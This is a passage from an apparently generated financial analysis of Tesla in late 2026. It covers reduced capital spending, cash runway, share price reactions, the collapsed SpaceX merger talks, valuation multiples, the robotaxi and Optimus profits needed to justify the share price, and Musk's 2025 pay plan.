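Taneja attributed the lower spending plan to efficient use of capital. That fits poorly with what Musk told Barclays in July, that he had asked his staff to spend as fast as they could without being too wasteful and that finishing sooner was worth some loss of efficiency. Tesla may have negotiated better prices since then, but it hasn't named any project that it now expects to finish for less.

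Ryan Lee of Direxion, which sells funds tied to Tesla's shares, thought the lower spending suggested "less of an 'all-in' approach" to AI than one would expect from Musk. A slower robotaxi roll-out could explain only a small part of the $5 billion cut, since building 20,000 fewer Cybercabs would save only about $600 million. Most of the cut must have come from factories, computers, chips or solar equipment.

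Tesla therefore seems most likely to have postponed the spending. Taneja still expects capital spending to grow over the next few years, which would be odd if Tesla had found a way to build the same things for a fifth less. It is harder to tell whether the projects themselves are late. Tesla started both the Cybercab and Optimus lines in 2026, so it hasn't fallen far behind on those factories, but it has delayed deliveries of the robot to outside customers. If Tesla adds the $5 billion to its 2027 budget and keeps the same completion dates, the cut will have made little difference.

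### How long Tesla can keep paying

Tesla can afford to keep funding the new businesses for quite a while even if they don't succeed. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its debts were $9.08 billion in June, according to Webull's (2026) summary of its quarterly report. Tesla has also arranged to borrow up to $30 billion, and in October it said it didn't plan to use any of that before the end of the year.

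Tesla's operations brought in $18.7 billion in cash over the four quarters to September. If that continued and capital spending rose to $30 billion a year, Tesla would use up $11.3 billion a year, and its cash would last four years. At $40 billion a year, it would last just over two years, or about three and a half if Tesla also borrowed the full $30 billion. Tesla would cut spending or sell shares well before its cash ran out.

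The car business is the weak point in this calculation because it still supplies most of the cash. If a slump halved the cash from operations while Tesla was spending $30 billion a year, its savings would last a little over two years instead of four. Tesla could probably handle either a two-year delay to its robotaxis or a bad slump in car sales without serious trouble. If both happened while it was also paying for its share of Terafab, it would have to raise money from lenders or shareholders just when the new businesses looked least promising.

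## How investors responded and what the share price assumes

Tesla's shares closed at about $367 on 7 December 2026, 26% below their December 2025 record of $498.83, according to *Tesla-Aktie stürzt ab* (2026). The price was close to its early April level, even though car sales had since recovered, the Cybercab had begun carrying passengers and Optimus production had started. Even this price makes sense only if Tesla's yearly profit grows more than 20-fold.

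### Which price moves came from the pivot

| Date | Share price | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | about $360 | Deliveries missed forecasts |
| 11 September | $365.44 | Cybercab rides and the federal inquiry had begun |
| 21 October | $386.47 | Last close before the third-quarter results |
| 4 November | $385.19 | Musk had confirmed merger talks with SpaceX |
| 5 November | $343.69 | A fall of nearly 11% in one day |
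| 4 December | about $409 | The press expected a merger by Christmas |
| 7 December | about $367 | The merger talks ended |

*Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Down 1.8%* (Ryder, 2026) gives the September price, and *Tesla Closes at $343.69 After Losing $41.50 on Thursday* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the November prices. The April figure is a rough estimate based on JPMorgan's $145 target, which was about 60% below the market price. The December figures are calculated from Tesla's market value and the size of the fall.

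The October results are the easiest event to connect with the pivot, because Tesla published them after the market closed, leaving little time for other news to move the price. The shares had risen more than 3% that day. Before trading opened the next morning, they were down nearly 5%, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉股价下跌2.8%，上一交易日跌幅超过10%* (2026). Tesla had reported much better cash flow than analysts expected, so investors were probably reacting to the thin profit or to the later dates for unsupervised FSD and Optimus.

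The shares also fell after the April results. Fortune's headline attributed the fall to low earnings, but Tesla had raised its spending plan by $5 billion the same day, and it's impossible to tell from the price how much each contributed. In September, paid Cybercab rides and the federal inquiry into the car began on the same day, so even a large move in the shares would have been poor evidence of how investors viewed either.

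The fall on 5 November probably had little to do with robotaxis. SpaceX's shares were down 7.4% during the day, according to 金融界's *马斯克旗下特斯拉与SpaceX股价双双重挫 特斯拉跌超10%* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Drops Nearly 9% in a Single Session, Erasing Over $100 Billion* (2026) appeared beside market figures showing the S&P 500 down 4.15% and the Nasdaq 100 down 5.93%. If those figures are for the same day, the wider market explains much of Tesla's fall, perhaps most of it, since Tesla usually moves more than the market. Republican losses in the midterm elections are a weak explanation because Americans had voted two days earlier, though Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, noted that the fall coincided with them.

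From 23 November, the share price moved mainly on news about the merger. Rumours of a deal lifted the shares about 10%, to a five-month high on 3 December, according to 中财网's *特斯拉SpaceX合并告吹 1680亿市值一日蒸发* (2026). They fell about 3% the next day, when the Nasdaq lost nearly 2.4%. On 7 December, after the talks ended, they fell 10.4% while the S&P 500 lost 1.0%, according to Kiplinger's *Nvidia, Tesla Drag the Nasdaq Down 360 Points*. The fall wiped out $168 billion of market value, Tesla's largest one-day loss. The shares were down another 2.8% just after trading opened on 8 December.

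### Why the SpaceX merger failed

Tesla and SpaceX each formed a special committee of directors in October to negotiate a merger. Musk, who runs both companies, told SpaceX's shareholders that month that he thought a merger was a good idea, but he stayed out of the negotiations because of his conflict of interest. The argument for merging was that the businesses increasingly overlap. They are building the Terafab chip plant together, and a merged company could combine Tesla's robots and factories with SpaceX's satellites and AI models (The Jerusalem Post's *Tesla, SpaceX end merger talks over valuation deadlock plunging Tesla shares*).

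SpaceX and Tesla both blamed price when they ended their merger talks. SpaceX cited a failure to agree on "price and other terms", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Almazora's *SpaceX-Tesla merger talks collapse as valuation gap sinks megadeal* (2026) reported that analysts at Yorkville Ives thought Tesla's side needed more than $475 a share. That was 16% above Tesla's last share price before the talks ended.

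Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, called a merger with SpaceX "a math problem". According to Stumpf in *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All*, Tesla's shares had already risen about 15% on hopes of a deal, and McNeill expected SpaceX to have to pay a further premium of 20% to 30%. SpaceX would then be paying 38% to 50% more than Tesla was worth before the rumours.

Tesla and SpaceX were reportedly discussing an all-share deal, so each side's stake in the merged company would depend on the price. SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion. At $475 a share, Tesla would have been worth about $1.88 trillion, and its shareholders would have received 51% of the merged company. SpaceX's directors refused, which isn't surprising. Tesla would have brought about two-thirds of the revenue but, going by the third quarter, only about 15% of the profit. SpaceX earned $4.4 billion that quarter and Tesla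 roughly $0.8 billion.

The directors' refusal is modest evidence that Tesla isn't worth $475 a share. They had every chance to study Tesla's plans, and Musk wanted the deal. But they were comparing Tesla's value with that of SpaceX's shares, which may be expensive too, and they had a duty to bargain.

Musk has more than 80% of SpaceX's votes but only about a fifth of Tesla's stock. Gil Luria of the investment bank DA Davidson argued that this left Tesla's committee free to say no. The merger would also have needed the support of half of all Tesla shares, so unvoted shares would have counted against it, and Tesla has many small shareholders, who often don't vote. In September the securities regulator had cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes retail investors' shares with the board (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*).

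Yorkville Ives still thinks a deal is possible later. For now, Tesla's price has to rest on Tesla's own businesses again.

### The price as a multiple of earnings

Tesla's last closing share price before the October results was $386.47, about 425 times its earnings of $0.91 a share over the four quarters to September. The price was about 225 times Tesla's adjusted earnings of $1.72 a share, which exclude the cost of paying staff in shares.

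One-off items don't explain the high multiple, because they roughly cancel out. A gain of about $1 billion on SpaceX shares raised second-quarter earnings, but Tesla recorded $1.13 billion of losses outside its normal operations in the two quarters before that.

Tully considered 15 times earnings generous for a carmaker, and at that multiple $0.91 of earnings would support a share price of about $14. Large, profitable technology companies have mostly traded at 20 to 40 times earnings in recent years. Even at 30 times adjusted earnings, Tesla would be worth about $52 a share, so about seven-eighths of the share price depended on profits that Tesla doesn't yet make.

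SpaceX is the closest comparison, since investors also value it for what it might become and for Musk. Before the merger talks ended, SpaceX was worth about 100 times its annualized third-quarter profit. Tesla was worth more than 500 times its profit on the same basis. SpaceX's revenue had grown 161% in a year, so its high multiple was easier to justify.

Tesla's total value depends on which shares are counted. At $386.47 a share, the company was worth $1.37 trillion using its diluted count of 3.54 billion shares, which includes shares it expects to issue under existing awards. Press reports give higher values for a given share price. 金融界 reported $1.37 trillion on 5 November, when the price was $346.32, which implies about 3.96 billion shares. The difference of about 420 million is almost exactly the size of Musk's 2025 share award, so the press figures probably include shares he hasn't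 earned yet.

### Working backwards from the price

An investor can start from the price and ask what profit would justify it. Tesla pays no dividend, so the whole return has to come from a higher share price. If Tesla is worth *V* today, investors want a return of *r* a year, and the shares trade at *M* times earnings after *n* years, the yearly profit Tesla then needs is:

*E* = *V*(1 + *r*)^*n* / *M*

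For investors to earn 10% a year for five years from a starting value of $1.37 trillion, Tesla must be worth about $2.2 trillion in 2031. At 30 times earnings, which assumes investors still expect good growth then, it would need an annual after-tax profit of $73 billion. Its profit over the past four quarters was about $3.2 billion.

| Return investors want | Profit needed in 2031 at 20 times earnings | At 30 times | At 40 times |
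|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | $101 billion | $67 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% a year | $110 billion | $73 billion | $55 billion |
| 12% a year | $121 billion | $80 billion | $60 billion |

If the profit is delayed until 2036, the middle figure rises from $73 billion to $118 billion, because investors would want five more years of returns. At the 7 December share price, every figure would be about 5% lower.

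Suppose the rest of Tesla earns $10 billion a year after tax by 2031, about three times what the whole company earns now. Robotaxis would then have to earn the other $63 billion. The next table shows how many robotaxis that would take, using the earlier estimates of profit per car with 60% of miles paid, after 21% tax.

| Fare and cost | Profit per car before tax | Robotaxis needed |
|---|---|---|
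| $1.00 a mile, estimated costs | −$8,520 | No number is enough |
| $1.50 a mile, estimated costs | $12,480 | 6.4 million |
| $2.00 a mile, estimated costs | $33,480 | 2.4 million |
| $1.50 a mile, Tesla's target of 30 cents per paid mile | $50,400 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 6.4 million cars would carry passengers for about 270 billion miles a year, about 8% of all the miles Americans drive. Fares would probably have to be below $1.50 a mile for robotaxis to replace that much private driving. At $30,000 each, the cars would cost $193 billion to build, over four times Tesla's cash. If Tesla reached its cost target, 1.6 million cars would be enough and would cost $48 billion. Cutting costs therefore matters more to the share price than expanding quickly to new cities.

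Tesla could earn the same profit from its Optimus robots. If it sold them for $30,000 each and kept a fifth of the price as profit after tax, it would need to sell 10.6 million a year, nearly everything its two planned factories could build. At $60,000 and the same margin, it would need to sell 5.3 million.

At $99 a month on half of Tesla's cars, FSD subscriptions would add about $3.7 billion a year after tax, assuming an 80% gross margin. That would replace the profit from only about 380,000 of the 6.4 million robotaxis. At $299 a month, subscriptions would replace the profit from more than a million.

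These numbers are too low in one respect, because they are calculated as if success were certain. A share price is closer to an average of good and bad outcomes. Morgan Stanley's bad and good cases are $137 and $841 a share. If those were the only two outcomes, a price of $386.47 would imply about a 35% chance of the good one.

The less likely success is, the more profit it must bring to justify the share price. If investors give the bad case a 50% chance, the good case must be worth about $636 a share today. That requires a profit of $121 billion in 2031 and about 11 million robotaxis at a fare of $1.50. If success has only a 25% chance, the profit must be $216 billion.

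Tesla's share price could still be reasonable, because a company that replaced a large share of the world's drivers and factory workers could earn far more than $216 billion a year. But Morgan Stanley expects only about 30,000 robotaxis in 2030. If it is right, most of the profit would have to come from other products or arrive much later.

### Musk's 2025 pay plan

Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk on 6 November 2025, with more than 75% of the votes cast. It could give him about 423.7 million shares over ten years, potentially worth around $1 trillion. The shares come in 12 equal parts, and to earn each one Musk must reach one target for Tesla's market value and one for its operations.

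| Measure | Target | Tesla in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $2 trillion for the first part, $8.5 trillion for the last | About $1.45 trillion after 7 December |
| Vehicles delivered since Tesla began | 20 million | About 10 million |
| Active FSD subscriptions | 10 million | 1.74 million |
| Robotaxis in commercial operation | 1 million | Probably under 2,000 without a driver |
| Humanoid robots delivered | 1 million | None to outside customers |
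| Adjusted EBITDA over four quarters | $50 billion at first, up to $400 billion | $15.3 billion in the year to June |

Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and the cost of share awards. Eight of the 12 operating targets are based on it, so Musk can't earn most of the award without a very large rise in profit.

The vehicle target is much easier. If Tesla keeps to the roughly 1.8 million vehicles a year that analysts expect for 2026, it will reach 20 million in under five and a half years. According to a footnote in its July slides, Tesla also counts unsupervised Robotaxis that it puts into service. A Cybercab that Tesla keeps for its own fleet therefore counts towards both the vehicle and the robotaxi target, so the vehicle target gives Musk no reason to sell cars that would earn more as taxis. This makes almost no difference for now because Tesla has so few Cybercabs.

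Musk could earn the first part of the award if Tesla reaches a market value of $2 trillion and sells enough ordinary cars, before any robot reaches a customer. He could also meet the FSD target without a self-driving car, because it counts driver-assistance users.

ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote, opposed Musk's pay plan, as did Norway's sovereign wealth fund and CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund. The Norwegian fund objected to the size of the award, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. The board replied that Musk would get nothing from the plan unless shareholders gained a great deal first, and warned that he might leave if they rejected it. Musk also wanted more voting power before Tesla built large numbers of robots.

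Musk's full award equals 12% of Tesla's present diluted shares. If he earned all of it by 2031, the dilution would mean Tesla needed a yearly profit of about $82 billion instead of $73 billion to give other shareholders the same return. They would hardly mind at a market value of $8.5 trillion. Dilution is a stronger objection to the first few parts of the award, which he could earn while the new businesses were still small.

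Shareholders backed Musk's pay again on 3 December 2026, in an advisory vote that created no new award, according to 李 (2026), in *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬，董事会主席获连任、称不能保证与SpaceX达成合并*. Tesla listed his 2025 pay as about $158.4 billion, but nearly all of that was an accounting estimate of the award's potential value, not cash he received.
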